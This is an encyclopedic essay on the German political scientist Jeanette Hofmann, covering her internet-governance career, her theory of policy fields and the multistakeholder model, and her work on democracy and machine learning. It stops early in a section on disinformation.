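# Jeanette Hofmann on internet governance and the regulation of AI

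## Hofmann's career in internet research and policy

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who studies internet governance, which is how governments, companies, engineers and civil society make rules, standards and shared arrangements for the internet. She is Professor of Internet Policy at the Freie Universität Berlin, leads a research group at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and is founding director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). She has researched the internet since the mid-1990s and democracy under digital technology for about ten years. Her main subjects in recent years have been disinformation and the regulation of platforms and AI, according to a short biography from the media conference Medientage (*Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*).

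She has also worked inside many of the bodies she writes about. She co-edited a document for the engineers who set the internet's technical standards, sat on a committee of the organisation that coordinates domain names, represented civil society at a UN summit and served for three years on a German parliamentary inquiry.

### From technology policy to the internet

Hofmann's 1992 doctorate at the Freie Universität was about German technology policy and the unspoken theories that shape how policymakers interpret reality. From 1993 to 1995 she worked in the computer science department of the Technical University of Berlin. She then moved to the WZB and its project group "Kulturraum Internet" (roughly, "the internet as a cultural space"), which studied the internet from the perspective of the social and cultural sciences. The Berlin arts festival transmediale's *Jeanette Hofmann* lists her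 as one of the group's three founders and dates the start of its work to 1994. Freie Universität Berlin's profile, *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, lists her as a member from 1995 to 1999.

The internet was an odd subject for a political scientist at the time. Haunss and Hofmann (2015) recall in *Entstehung von Politikfeldern* ("The emergence of policy fields") that many German observers in the early 1990s took the internet for an academic toy. They expected a better network to replace it, one that states would agree on by treaty and run themselves.

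Hofmann led the WZB's work on internet governance from 2000. During this time she was also an interim professor in Duisburg-Essen and took part in a Bremen research centre on the changing state. Between 2007 and 2010 she worked at the London School of Economics, in its Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation. She then returned to the WZB, where she took charge of the project group "The Internet Policy Field" in 2013 and now leads the group "Politics of Digitalization". She has held a chair at the Freie Universität since January 2017. In the summer of 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, she taught a seminar on artificial intelligence and the question of social control.

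### Work in the internet's own institutions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open body of engineers that writes the internet's technical standards. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Elfter Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), a German parliamentary commission's interim report on internet governance, describes the IETF's method. An engineer circulates a proposal as a "request for comments" and colleagues criticise it. Adoption is voluntary, and the proposal becomes a standard in practice once enough network administrators use it.

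Hofmann, who also studied IETF standard-setting as a researcher, joined the editorial group of the IETF's "problem statement" working group in 2003. By then the IETF had several thousand participants, who had many complaints about it. *IETF Problem Statement* (Davies, 2004) condensed almost a year of mailing-list argument into a list of root causes. Hofmann co-wrote the sequel on how to address them, *IETF Problem Resolution Process* (Davies and Hofmann, 2004), which separated structural problems from routine ones that the IETF could fix at once, such as poor tracking of open issues.

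The structural complaints were about power. One or two members of the steering group could delay a document indefinitely, and leaders tended to come from the same small group of people. "Rough consensus", which the IETF counts among its core values, works best in small groups whose members share a viewpoint and goals, and it is not obvious that several thousand engineers do. The working group agreed on the routine repairs but on none of the structural proposals, so Davies and Hofmann passed those back to the steering group (IESG). The IESG's announcement, *Document Action* (2004), presents the text as a historical record and "not as a set of instructions" for reform. Editors of such a document record what a group discussed, so it is poor evidence of Hofmann's own opinions. In editing it, though, she saw up close how an open, voluntary body failed to agree on its own reform.

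The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), founded in September 1998, is a private non-profit in California that coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. Before then, a US company, Network Solutions, registered names first come, first served, which led to lawsuits with trademark owners and resentment of US control over the system. Hofmann belonged to a working group of NGOs and academics that studied ICANN from 2000 to 2002. In 2004 and 2005 she was a voting member of its Nominating Committee, which fills some of ICANN's board seats.

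At the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments disagreed over who should oversee internet names and addresses. The United States and the European Union wanted to keep ICANN, while China, India, Brazil and South Africa wanted a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments make the decisions. The Geneva summit asked for a working group on the question, and half of the group's 40 members came from outside government, which was new for the UN.

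At WSIS, Hofmann co-coordinated the Internet Governance Caucus, in which civil society groups worked out their positions, and represented civil society within the German government's delegation. The Internet Governance Forum's *Hofmann, Jeanette* dates the caucus post to 2004–2006, while *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, a curriculum vitae from her institute, HIIG, dates all her summit work to 2003–2005.

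The Tunis summit ended in a compromise. ICANN kept its role, and the UN Secretary-General would convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society debate internet policy as equals but make no binding decisions. Hofmann sat on the forum's advisory committee from 2006 to 2010 and is a member of its German steering committee. She also co-chaired the 2014 NETmundial meeting on the future of internet governance.

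### The Enquete-Kommission of the Bundestag

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, took up internet policy late, after a public dispute over blocking websites. In 2009 the family minister proposed a law under which the federal police would keep secret lists of websites with child sexual abuse material and internet providers would have to block them. Opponents wanted the authorities to have the material deleted instead, and warned that a blocking system could later be used for other content. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against the proposal. The Bundestag passed the law that summer, but it was never applied, and parliament repealed it in 2011.

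The opponents had plainly known more about the internet than the ministry, and Haunss and Hofmann attribute the cross-party wish for an Enquete-Kommission to this. An Enquete-Kommission is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a question too broad for the ordinary committees. The opposition usually asks for one. In *Enquete-Kommission Internet und digitale Gesellschaft (Enquete Commission on Internet and Digital Society)*, Gollatz, Herweg and Hofmann (2015) describe how this one worked from May 2010 to April 2013, with 17 members of parliament and 17 experts from industry, trade unions, civil society and academia. Hofmann was one of the experts.

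Experts on such a commission are full participants, unlike specialists whom a committee invites to a hearing. They worked with the politicians in twelve project groups, and each group wrote a report with recommendations. Experts who disagreed with the majority could also sign supplementary texts, and several did. The commission's final report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), includes personal assessments by the experts. Hofmann's is titled "Die Enquete war ein Netzknoten" (the Enquete was a network node).

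The commission also experimented with its own procedures. Bundestag committees normally meet in private, but the commission put all 20 of its sessions online and ran a platform on which citizens could submit proposals. Fewer people than expected used its blogs and forums to talk to members. The project group on international matters and internet governance, which started work only in June 2012, drew 79 registered participants and nine proposals.

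That group was the only one of the twelve to agree unanimously on both its account of the facts and its recommendations. It wanted to keep the existing bodies, and it opposed new state rules for technical standards as long as those bodies remained committed to an open and free internet. It objected to the US government's direct control over ICANN and called for broader oversight. It endorsed the multistakeholder model, in which governments, business, civil society and technical experts take part in making policy, and suggested that German ministries try it when preparing national positions for international conferences.

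The group was less happy with Germany's own performance. Several ministries dealt with internet governance without enough staff for it, it was hard to tell who was responsible for what, and members of the Bundestag rarely attended international conferences. Parts of the report's history of the domain name system cite a paper that Hofmann wrote at the WZB in 2007, but the report's optimism is the project group's own. The group saw international internet regulation as "a laboratory for new policy models" that deserved more attention in Germany.

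### How a policy field comes into being

Hofmann turned the German experience into a research question about how policy fields emerge. She and the political scientist Sebastian Haunss point out that before 1988 hardly anyone would have found it plausible to speak of "climate policy", which now looks like a field of its own. They start from an existing definition of a policy field as a lasting constellation of problems, actors, institutions and measures, and find that it leaves out politics. Pupils, teachers, schools and lessons make up such a constellation, but school policy exists only once people argue in public about the aims and funding of schools.

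Haunss and Hofmann argue that a new field can form only where two conditions coincide and hold for some time. The first is politicisation, in which an issue enters public debate or the political institutions and people come to see that things could be otherwise. The second is *Besonderung*, which they translate as "individuation", in which actors succeed in claiming that the issue is distinct and that existing institutions and rules can no longer deal with it properly. The opposite of individuation is subsumption, where officials or lawyers place the new matter in an existing category. Haunss and Hofmann find a German example for each of the four combinations of the two conditions being present or absent.

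| | Subsumption under existing rules | Individuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little public conflict** | Administrators absorb the issue (building out the network) | Special rules and institutions develop, but no new field (net neutrality) |
| **Public conflict** | An established policy field absorbs the issue (copyright online) | A new policy field can emerge (the Enquete-Kommission and the government's Digital Agenda) |

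Copyright caused the loudest dispute. The fight over file sharing helped create a new party, the Pirates, and in 2012 protests helped defeat ACTA, an international agreement on enforcing intellectual property, in the European Parliament. Yet both sides argued from existing principles. Rights holders wanted the law of physical goods extended to digital ones, and their opponents appealed to civil liberties and democratic procedure. Hardly anyone with influence said that digital goods needed their own rules, so the dispute did not create a field of internet policy.

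Net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all data alike, was a distinct idea with a name, and a 2012 reform gave the government powers to protect it. But those powers were part of telecommunications law, which focused on competition, and the public took little notice until 2013, when Deutsche Telekom announced data caps that would exempt its own services.

Haunss and Hofmann expect new fields to be rare, since subsumption and depoliticisation are how administrations normally work. Their scheme sorts cases well but is harder to test as an explanation. The evidence comes from one country and one would-be field, which they chose because it supplied an example for every category. They also do not say how much conflict a new field requires or how long that conflict has to last. A note in the article discloses that Hofmann had been a member of the commission used as the example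 for the fourth category.

In 2015 they thought that either Germany would create a ministry for the internet or one of the three ministries that shared responsibility for the subject would take it over. The Bundestag had created a standing committee on the digital agenda, but it met in private and had only an advisory role. Germany got a federal ministry for digital affairs in May 2025.

Her WZB group continued to study how policy fields emerge. *Entstehung von Politikfeldern* (Bergemann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) collected the results of a workshop that compared cases. Two of its editors, Hösl and Kniep, later examined organisation charts and interviewed officials to see how internet departments had developed in the economics and interior ministries. In *Auf den Spuren eines Politikfeldes*, they conclude that new policy fields also arise inside old institutions. The existence of a separate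 ministry is therefore a doubtful test of whether a field exists.

### The Berlin institutes and her current posts

HIIG opened in Berlin in 2012, with the WZB as a founding partner. Hofmann has been one of its directors since April of that year, and internet policy and governance was her area from the start. Kirsten Gollatz, a former HIIG project leader who wrote the Enquete case study with Hofmann, worked on the conditions for free expression online, the rules that private companies set across borders, and the automation of rule-making for online communication, according to HIIG's *Kirsten Gollatz*.

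In 2017 Hofmann joined the Weizenbaum Institute, where she is a principal investigator. She first led two groups, one on democracy and digitalisation and one on quantification and social regulation. Since September 2022 she has led one group, "Technology, Power and Domination", from the WZB. It studies the shifts in power that come with digital technologies and how society and politics respond to them. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Technology, Power, and Domination*, one strand of the research examines civil society groups that develop their own approaches to shaping and regulating technology, and another compares regulation across countries and regions.

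Hofmann has also continued her advisory work. From 2018 to 2020 she served on the European Commission's expert group on the platform economy, and in 2018 and 2019 she chaired the independent commission for a German federal government report on civic engagement. The Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann* also lists her on the standing committee on digital society of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and, since 2023, on the steering committee of the International Observatory on Information and Democracy. In October 2025 she joined acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. Her newest post is on the media council of the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, for a term from January 2026 to the end of 2031.

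## What governance means and why the multistakeholder model is a fiction

Hofmann's view of governance began with fieldwork among engineers. From 1996 to 1998, she and two colleagues from the "Kulturraum Internet" group, Sabine Helmers and Ute Hoffmann, studied the internet as ethnographers, by taking part in it. They ran their own mailing list and followed the arguments in the culture around the Unix operating system, in Usenet's public discussion groups, and in the IETF. The IETF's engineers were then working on a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP), the standard for addressing machines and moving data between networks.

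### Agreement without votes

The engineers followed a slogan coined by the computer scientist David Clark. They rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code", which means broad agreement short of unanimity, and software that already works. No state enforced the result, but Helmers, Hoffmann and Hofmann (2000) conclude in *Internet... the Final Frontier*, the English version of their ethnography, that change on the network is neither anarchic nor arbitrary. Coordination is spread over many people and machines, and individual preferences can add up to a definitive standard. Network administrators choose protocols individually, but once enough of them have picked the same one, anyone who doesn't use it can't communicate with them.

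The choices were also political. *Monkeys, typewriters and networks* (Hoffmann and Hofmann 2002) shows this through an earlier dispute between the telephone companies and the computer scientists who built the internet. In the late 1960s most states ran their own telephone networks, and the monopoly often covered users' equipment too (the German post office was still defending its monopoly on modems in the 1980s). When the telephone companies designed a data network, they modelled it on their telephone networks. They assumed that every computer in a country would eventually connect through one central network under one operator. Their standard, X.25, chosen in 1976, therefore hardly provided for links to private networks, which the companies regarded as a temporary inconvenience.

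The computer scientists, by contrast, wanted distant machines to share computing capacity because it was expensive. They settled on packet switching, which cuts data into small pieces that share the available lines instead of reserving one, as a telephone call does. Paul Baran, one of the method's two inventors, wanted a military network that could survive an attack, so he distributed control over many independent nodes that could find new routes if others failed. Staff at AT&T, the American telephone company, thought the idea preposterous.

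Engineers argued this out in standards committees, far from public view. According to Hoffmann and Hofmann, they were also arguing about whether a network's operators or its users should govern the flow of information. European governments backed X.25, which lost. The two researchers attribute the internet's success largely to a series of accidents, so that success is weak evidence that the engineers' way of making rules was better.

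The dispute over IP's successor showed the method under strain. In *Interaktionsraum Internet ... The Final Report*, a review of the ethnography's German edition, Knud Böhle (1999) highlights two findings from that case. It had become hard to make any standard generally binding on so large a network, and technical standards implied a kind of spatial planning (*Raumordnungspolitik*) that was far from neutral between interests. Addresses are the clearest example. They had been a public good, but their administration was passing to the companies that sell internet access. This gave those companies influence over how the network was regulated, so the market was concentrating control despite the network's distributed technology.

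Growth had similar effects elsewhere. Usenet split into districts with different forms of control, and no single set of rules covered it any longer. Firewalls protected sites from abuse but undermined the old habit of sharing resources. Helmers, Hoffmann and Hofmann did not treat these changes as the loss of a better past, and noted that the collapses people kept predicting had not happened and that the network was coping remarkably well.

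Böhle's one complaint was that he wanted to know who paid the engineers, how far they depended on their employers, and what kind of company gave its staff time for such work. The ethnography described a culture that saw itself as free-floating but left the material conditions of that freedom largely unexplored. This complaint matters for everything Hofmann later wrote about participation.

### Internet governance as a search

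By 2005 Hofmann had a definition of internet governance that fitted these observations. The English summary of her article *Internet Governance* (Hofmann, 2005) describes it as a search for legitimate and stable ways to fill a regulatory void. The void exists because nobody applied state sovereignty, the principle that governs international telecommunications, to the internet. Fifteen years later *Who Governs the Internet?* (Lahmann and Engelmann, 2020), a guide published by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, still opened with her phrase for internet governance, an "open, collective process of searching".

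The best-known definition from the same year came out of the UN summit process and describes internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, norms, rules and programmes by governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Hofmann's definition leaves those roles open and makes the question of who may set rules for the internet, and in what capacity, part of the search.

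She divides the search into three calmer periods, in which the pace of change slowed for a while:

- Until about the mid-1990s there was a technical regime centred on the IETF. Governing the internet more or less meant writing standards and administering addresses and names.
- After the privatisation of the network's infrastructure came an attempt at self-governance independent of the state. The US government initiated ICANN in 1998 to put it into practice.
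- The UN summit, WSIS, then moved the discussion towards governments. It also let in governments from developing countries and international NGOs, who brought up human rights, digital divides and cultural diversity.

Hofmann argues that the middle period failed because the parties involved in ICANN could not agree on policy, and many of them did not want to delegate authority to it in the first place. Openness could not compensate for these problems. By 2005 state intervention had lost its bad reputation, and interest was growing in what people had begun to call a multistakeholder approach.

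Hofmann did not always think that the participants wanted to find something, as the word "search" suggests. Thapa, Opiela and Tiemann (2019), in *Internet Governance as an Arena of International Politics*, report that in 2007 she considered the creation of the IGF a case of "forum shifting", a move to a new venue to divert and delay.

It also did not produce an agreed purpose. Asked in 2020 for Lahmann and Engelmann's guide whether internet governance had become a policy field, Hofmann pointed to a subculture with its own jargon, expertise and even sense of humour. Institutions had also grown up around it. But she saw no consensus on any one good that needed protection and could mobilise broad support. She said most people were more or less indifferent to the subject, if they knew of it at all.

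### Governance as reflexive coordination

Defining *internet* governance as a search leaves open what governance is in general, a question Hofmann took up with Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz in *Between Coordination and Regulation* (2017). They start from a contradiction in the research, where scholars commonly use "governance" to mean deliberate steering but just as commonly describe the internet as an order that emerges from scattered activities that nobody steers.

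Equating governance with regulation resolves the contradiction but excludes much of what keeps the internet in order. The three define regulation as a targeted intervention by a public or private actor to influence how others behave. An administrator who adopts an IETF standard because neighbouring networks use it is not regulating anyone, but thousands of such decisions determine what the internet can do.

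The opposite solution, calling every form of coordination governance, makes the term too broad to distinguish anything in particular. People coordinate whenever they queue, answer an email or agree on a file format.

Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz define governance as reflexive coordination. Everyday coordination mostly runs on routine, but now and then a routine becomes problematic, and the people involved have to question it and work out how to coordinate from then on. Governance happens in these situations, which Hofmann and her co-authors call "critical moments".

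Under this definition, the old "first come, first served" registration of domain names was only coordination as long as nobody objected. A trademark owner could even sue over one name without disputing the routine, since a judge could simply apply trademark law. Governance began when people disputed the routine itself, as they soon did, asking whether the rule was fair, who had the right to replace it, and why a single American company was handing out the names. ICANN's 1999 procedure, which lets trademark owners challenge a registration, is a form of regulation that came out of this dispute. Registering a name has since become routine again, under different rules.

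The definition fits this case well. It explains why governance can occur without a government and often without a formal institution. It also means researchers should look for moments of friction instead of organisations with "governance" in their name. It shares a central idea with the concept of politicisation in Hofmann's work with Haunss, which is that people come to see that things could be otherwise.

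The 2017 definition is weakest on routines that nobody questions. The telephone monopolies ordered communication for decades without much dispute, and a company might do the same through default settings that millions of users accept without thinking. Under the definition, a company that sets such defaults to steer its users is regulating them, but there is no governance until someone objects. A researcher who looks only at critical moments will therefore miss the cases in which power is secure enough to prevent them.

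### Why she calls the multistakeholder model a fiction

Policymaking with several formally recognised groups is older than the internet. In *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, Hofmann (2020) traces it to the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, where governments, employers and workers negotiate. In newer arrangements, civil society groups typically replace trade unions. The term "multistakeholder" entered internet governance in 2005 at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), where the choice between private and public regulation had stalled much of the negotiation. The multistakeholder approach offered a middle ground and quickly became a norm that hardly anyone felt the need to justify.

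That success puzzled her, because research had mostly found such arrangements disappointing. Researchers usually respond to such findings by looking for the causes of failure and suggesting repairs, but Hofmann asked why the model was so popular despite its record.

Hofmann argues that politics always needs stories, because reality is messy and ambiguous and people can act together only if they share a selective, simplified account of it. In *Multi-Stakeholderism in Internet Governance* (2016), she calls the multistakeholder concept a fiction in this sense, and says expressly that she does not mean an invented reality. She draws on the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi, who holds that democracy also depends on fictions. "Civil society" and "the public sphere" are other fictions that people treat as facts and organise their conduct around.

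She then argues that the concept is performative, meaning that it changes how the people who use it behave and gives them expectations and benchmarks. Those who identify with the tale of inclusion and bottom-up policymaking work hard to make it true, even where its goals are what Ezrahi would call a publicly "believable impossibility".

Hofmann sets out the tale's promises most clearly in the 2020 chapter. It promises that everyone affected by global rules will be represented, including otherwise marginal groups, and that policymaking beyond the nation state will become more democratic. It also promises better results, because the participants bring expertise that governments lack and learn from each other. Hofmann reads this as a romance, in the sense of the historian Hayden White, who argued that scholars and politicians arrange facts into the same plots as novelists. In this plot, the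 struggle for the greater good has at least a hint of a happy ending. She thinks people believe in the solution largely because the problems in the story are real.

### Where practice falls short

Hofmann tests the promises on two bodies in which she has worked. The IGF was the first organisation in the field with an explicitly multistakeholder foundation, and representation there depends on sorting people into groups. The UN's categories were unpopular from the start. Civil society and the technical community both felt misrepresented and asked for categories of their own. The categories mattered because they determine each group's share of committee seats and places on panels. They are also based on the assumption that people with the same kind of employer hold similar political views, which is often untrue of governments and even less true of civil society, the model's keenest advocate.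 Hofmann cites the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who wrote in 2010 that participants spent "countless hours" holding the groups together and negotiating the boundaries between them.

Hofmann examines democracy through the case of ICANN. ICANN does not call itself a democracy, but it says that its model puts individuals, industry, non-commercial interests and governments on an equal level. Its most formal policy-making procedure has at least 15 steps, with rounds of reports and public comment, and has become more open over the years. The board then decides on advice from ICANN's staff, whom Hofmann describes as a very influential but informal filter. Critics of this arrangement usually demand that ICANN live up to the multistakeholder model rather than reject the model, and they have fought for new mechanisms to hold the board to account. This is her best evidence that the concept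 is performative, because critics can use the fiction as a standard against the organisation.

The promise of better results is harder to check because participants in the IGF do not agree on what would count as a result. Some think its discussions are a waste of time, while others believe they slowly bring norms and expertise together. No study had measured the forum's impact when the chapter appeared, so the IGF case shows the lack of an agreed standard of success more than it shows failure. Hofmann's evidence of failure comes from research in other fields, such as Pattberg and Widerberg's survey of partnerships for sustainable development. Most of those partnerships produced no new global norms and did little to include marginalised groups. It is reasonable to suspect that internet governance is similar, but the survey does not establish this.

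The NETmundial meeting, which Hofmann co-chaired, shows how the fiction works. Brazil hosted it in São Paulo in April 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had damaged trust in the existing arrangements. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society drafted a non-binding statement together. Hofmann cites it as a sign of the model's rise, since it acknowledged the multistakeholder approach as the general basis of internet governance. But the statement also left several questions for later discussion, including net neutrality, the roles of the different groups and the meaning of "equal footing" between them. The meeting had thus endorsed a model whose central term its participants could not yet define. This reading applies Hofmann's argument to the meeting; her chapter mentions the declaration only in passing.

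Hofmann concludes that the multistakeholder model's main achievement has been to give a scattered community an identity and a sense of direction. The model has become an end in itself, and it draws attention from results to procedure. She asks whether it is time to abandon the model but does not call for doing so. If politics cannot do without fictions, another would take its place. She thinks researchers should instead stop romanticizing the story, including the parts that academics have written. She also does not infer that governments would do better on their own, since the shortcomings of negotiation between states made the story attractive.

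Pohle's *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* (2016) builds on both Hofmann's article on the multistakeholder model as a fiction and her work with Katzenbach and Gollatz. Pohle examines how a UN working group tried to give meaning to "enhanced cooperation", a diplomatic phrase from the 2005 summit that governments had been arguing about ever since.

### Objections about power

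Critics of the multistakeholder model often say that it hides who is really in charge. Malcolm (2015) warns in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* that the label can cover processes that offer little chance of meaningful inclusion and may, at worst, be a front. Thapa and colleagues cite Daniel Drezner, who argued in 2004 that the non-state participants often act as delegates of government interests. They also cite Madeline Carr's observation that the model seemed to succeed as long as most participants shared an idea of what the internet was for. China, Russia and Iran now openly contest that idea.

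Hofmann's account can accommodate part of this criticism. She accepts that influence over public discourse is very unequal, and she takes up Powers and Jablonski's point about how a weak process can silence its critics. If a policy gains legitimacy from the presence of every group, each group comes under pressure to attend, and those who attend find it harder to say that the process achieved nothing.

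Hofmann studies the structure of the multistakeholder story rather than the strategies of the people who tell it, because she argues that no single actor can shape a public discourse. Her approach helps explain why people stay loyal to a disappointing model, but it cannot show who benefits from it. To find out whether companies or governments get their way under the model, a researcher would have to compare what each party wanted with what it got, and trace who paid for whose participation. Böhle had asked for something similar in 1999.

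The opposite challenge comes from people who think self-governance works. Mueller was once sceptical of the UN process. In 2007 he and two co-authors called the principles behind it "vague and indeterminate", as Thapa and colleagues recall. His *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), a history of how the United States gave up control of ICANN, makes a stronger case for self-governance by non-state actors. Some facts support him. Many governments had demanded more direct influence over ICANN for years. But when the US government gave up control in 2016, ICANN stayed a private body, in which governments have an advisory committee alongside the other groups.

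Hofmann's 2020 chapter does not refute Mueller's case, because the two scholars apply different tests. ICANN can be independent of states and keep the domain name system running while its board still has final authority over the people it claims to treat as equals. Her evidence concerns the gap between ICANN's practice and its promise of equality, so it would count against Mueller only if self-governance had to be democratic to succeed. The 2016 handover does not settle Drezner's objection either, since a private ICANN in California was what Washington had wanted from the beginning.

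In an interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink about her time on ICANN's Nominating Committee, Hofmann suggested that self-governance needs protection for minorities and other safeguards familiar from constitutions, as well as open participation.

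## Democracy, the public sphere and machine learning

Hofmann, Kersting and colleagues recall in *Politikwissenschaft und die digitale Gesellschaft* (2019) that expectations of digital technology were mostly optimistic in the 1990s and early 2000s and mostly critical by the 2010s. Hofmann objects to an assumption shared by many optimists and critics, that technology drives change and society has to adapt. In an expert paper for *Digitalisierung und Engagement* (2021), published by the German civic engagement network BBE, she compares this to a car with technology at the wheel and society in the back seat, able to watch the journey but not steer. She holds that digital technology contributes a great deal to political change but does not determine it.

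### Mediated democracy

Hofmann set out the theory behind this view in *Mediated democracy* (2019). She argues that representative democracy always depends on communication technology. The citizens of a large country will never all meet, so they need media to learn about common concerns and to think of themselves as one public. Political action also shapes those media. She uses "mediated democracy" to name a way of studying this relationship, not a type of democracy.

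Her historical model is Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983), a book about how people came to think of themselves as nations. The printing press plays a surprisingly small part in Anderson's account. It was necessary, but it could not have produced a nation alone. Interest in non-religious writing grew, more people learned to read, and larger language communities formed across regions, which gave newspapers a market. Thousands of strangers then read the same paper on the same morning, knowing that the others were too, and began to feel that they belonged together. National politics influenced the newspapers in return.

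Hofmann wants researchers to tell the story of digital media in the same way. She calls technology a "space of possibilities", a phrase from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, and adds the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between "medium" and "form". The medium is everything a technology could become, which nobody can observe directly, and a form is one of the things people have made of it. The telephone administrations' computer networks, such as Minitel in France and BTX in Germany, were one form of data networking. Their designers pictured users as "tele readers" who would call up official information and shopping offers on simple terminals. Public debate would have developed quite differently on such networks.

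The internet won instead, and Hofmann links its rise to the politics of the time. Governments were privatising the telephone networks, the protective welfare state had lost support, and citizens were organising outside the parties. A network without a centre suited these changes, and its admirers soon described its technical principles in the language of individual freedom. They paid little attention to institutions that could limit private power.

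She similarly argues that social networks did not cause the troubles of representative democracy. Class loyalties had weakened, parties had moved to the centre and turnout had begun to fall across Europe long before such networks existed. People who already distrusted the established institutions used them as a "training ground" for other kinds of political action. Movements such as Fridays for Future grew quickly with little formal organisation, and some parties began to imitate them. Hofmann cites the political scientist Helen Margetts, who argues that even a "like" can matter because it signals to others that a cause has support.

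The order of events rules out social media as the original cause of the decline, but they could still have made it faster or worse, which is what many critics mean. The idea of mutual influence is difficult to refute, since a researcher can describe almost any outcome as the joint product of media and politics. Hofmann offers "building blocks" for a concept rather than a finished model, and the idea works best as a warning against explanations with a single cause.

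Citizens also do not all take up the new possibilities equally. Hofmann chaired the commission for the federal report on civic engagement, and her paper for BBE draws on a survey done for that report. Nearly 64 per cent of the young people surveyed had been socially or politically active in the previous year, and almost 22 per cent of young adults were active digitally. But digital campaigners on climate, sea rescue and discrimination came overwhelmingly from the educated middle class, and young people with the lowest school-leaving certificate were hardly represented among the politically active. The commission attributed this mostly to a lack of opportunities rather than a lack of motivation.

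### What counts as digital democracy

In everyday use, digital democracy means democracy with online tools, such as electronic petitions or the platform on which the Bundestag's Enquete-Kommission collected citizens' proposals. In *Digital Democracy*, Berg and Hofmann (2021) define the term more broadly, as the relationship between collective self-government and the digital infrastructures that mediate it.

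The difference affects what a researcher studies. If digital democracy is a set of tools, democracy itself stays much as it was, and the main question is whether the tools work. Berg and Hofmann's definition includes a video platform's recommendation system, even though nobody built it for politics, because it influences which issues citizens hear about. It also includes a party that reorganises itself around an online platform. Berg and Hofmann expect such changes to be open-ended and reject any simple account of democracy's "demise or renewal". Their definition would also cover a country where digital infrastructure has made self-government worse, so a researcher needs another standard to judge whether a change is an improvement.

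### Machine learning and political participation

Hofmann took this approach to AI in a public lecture, *Imagining Democracy through the Lens of Learning Machines*, at the University of Hamburg in November 2022, and in a chapter with her WZB colleague Clara Iglesias Keller for Heinlein and Huchler's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft* (2024). Hofmann and Iglesias Keller mostly avoid the term "AI" as too vague and write instead about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to classify or predict new cases.

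Much of the research they review treats machine learning as an outside threat that could violate fundamental rights or replace democratic decisions. The computing scholar Dan McQuillan, for example, compares AI to "dark matter", which is invisible but pulls other systems into new shapes. Rostalski and Thiel noted in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für demokratische Partizipation* (2021) that the debate on AI and democracy has also concentrated on whether digital media polarise people and make them easier to manipulate.

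Hofmann and Iglesias Keller accept that automated systems have done real harm by reproducing bias when distributing welfare, evaluating teachers and predicting reoffending. But they object that critics often measure machine learning against an imagined future in which neither the technology nor democracy can change. Machine learning is still immature, and people with competing interests will keep changing it. Democracies also constantly renegotiate their rights and institutions.

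They use Jürgen Habermas's distinction between private and public autonomy to describe that renegotiation. Private autonomy consists of the individual rights that allow people to develop their own views and lives, while public autonomy is the ability to take part in collective decisions. Each depends on the other, because people need rights to participate and secure those rights by participating. A technology that affects one will therefore affect the other.

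When content moderation software helps decide which posts people see on a platform, for example, speakers start writing posts that will do well with it. Legislators who want to protect free expression then have new things to regulate, such as how far a platform must explain its algorithms. The right still exists, but its practical scope has changed, and citizens can argue about what it should now include.

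Their example of the rational citizen concerns a more basic assumption of democracy, that people can judge political questions for themselves. Behavioural economists have collected evidence that human decisions often follow unconscious rules of thumb and turn out badly. Companies and other organisations now hold large amounts of data on people's psychology and behaviour, which software can use to predict what they will do. As people see more of these predictions and recommendations, the ideal of the rational citizen may look weaker, and giving algorithms a greater say "for our own benefit" may seem more sensible.

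Hofmann and Iglesias Keller point out that this conclusion does not follow from the data. People knew about human irrationality long before machine learning, and climate change is evidence enough of it. Citizens can conclude that machines should decide more, or they can stay "disappointment-proof" and keep defending self-government. The chapter does not apply this point to election campaigns, but the same choice arises there. A campaign team that uses voter data to find out which message triggers which reaction treats voters as objects of prediction, but it could use the same data to learn which problems people want solved.

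Hofmann and Iglesias Keller are less convincing on bias. They argue that all learning is biased, whether by people or machines, and they cite studies of judges. In one, members of Brazil's Supreme Court were more likely to disagree with a ruling when a female colleague had reported it. They want people to be able to contest automated decisions, which is partly how legal systems deal with fallible judges. They also consider the computer scientist Reuben Binns's argument that a human should stay involved, because justice requires someone to assess each case on its own merits.

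Contestability is a good demand, but the comparison with judges makes machines look better than they are. A judge has to give reasons and hears one case at a time, whereas a faulty model can repeat the same error in thousands of cases, and the people affected may not know that a model was involved.

Hofmann and Iglesias Keller are hopeful because automated decisions have become a political issue. Researchers complained about discrimination and opacity, formed communities around fairness and accountability, and pressed developers to consider the effects on people early on. Rules such as the EU's AI Act can then influence the technology as well as its use. This is good evidence that machine learning can be changed. But much of the pressure came from people who had described machine learning as a danger. Hofmann and Iglesias Keller find this alarm too rigid, although it helped produce the openness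 they value.

### Disinformation and persuasion

Hofmann is similarly cautious about blaming social media for disinformation and extremism, though in her December 2021 paper for BBE she describes a growing normalisation of threats, slander and conspiracy theories. She says that criminal law now often sets the limits of what people can say in public, where shared manners used to. She also reports that extremist groups use social networks to find each other across borders and to coordinate disinformation campaigns.

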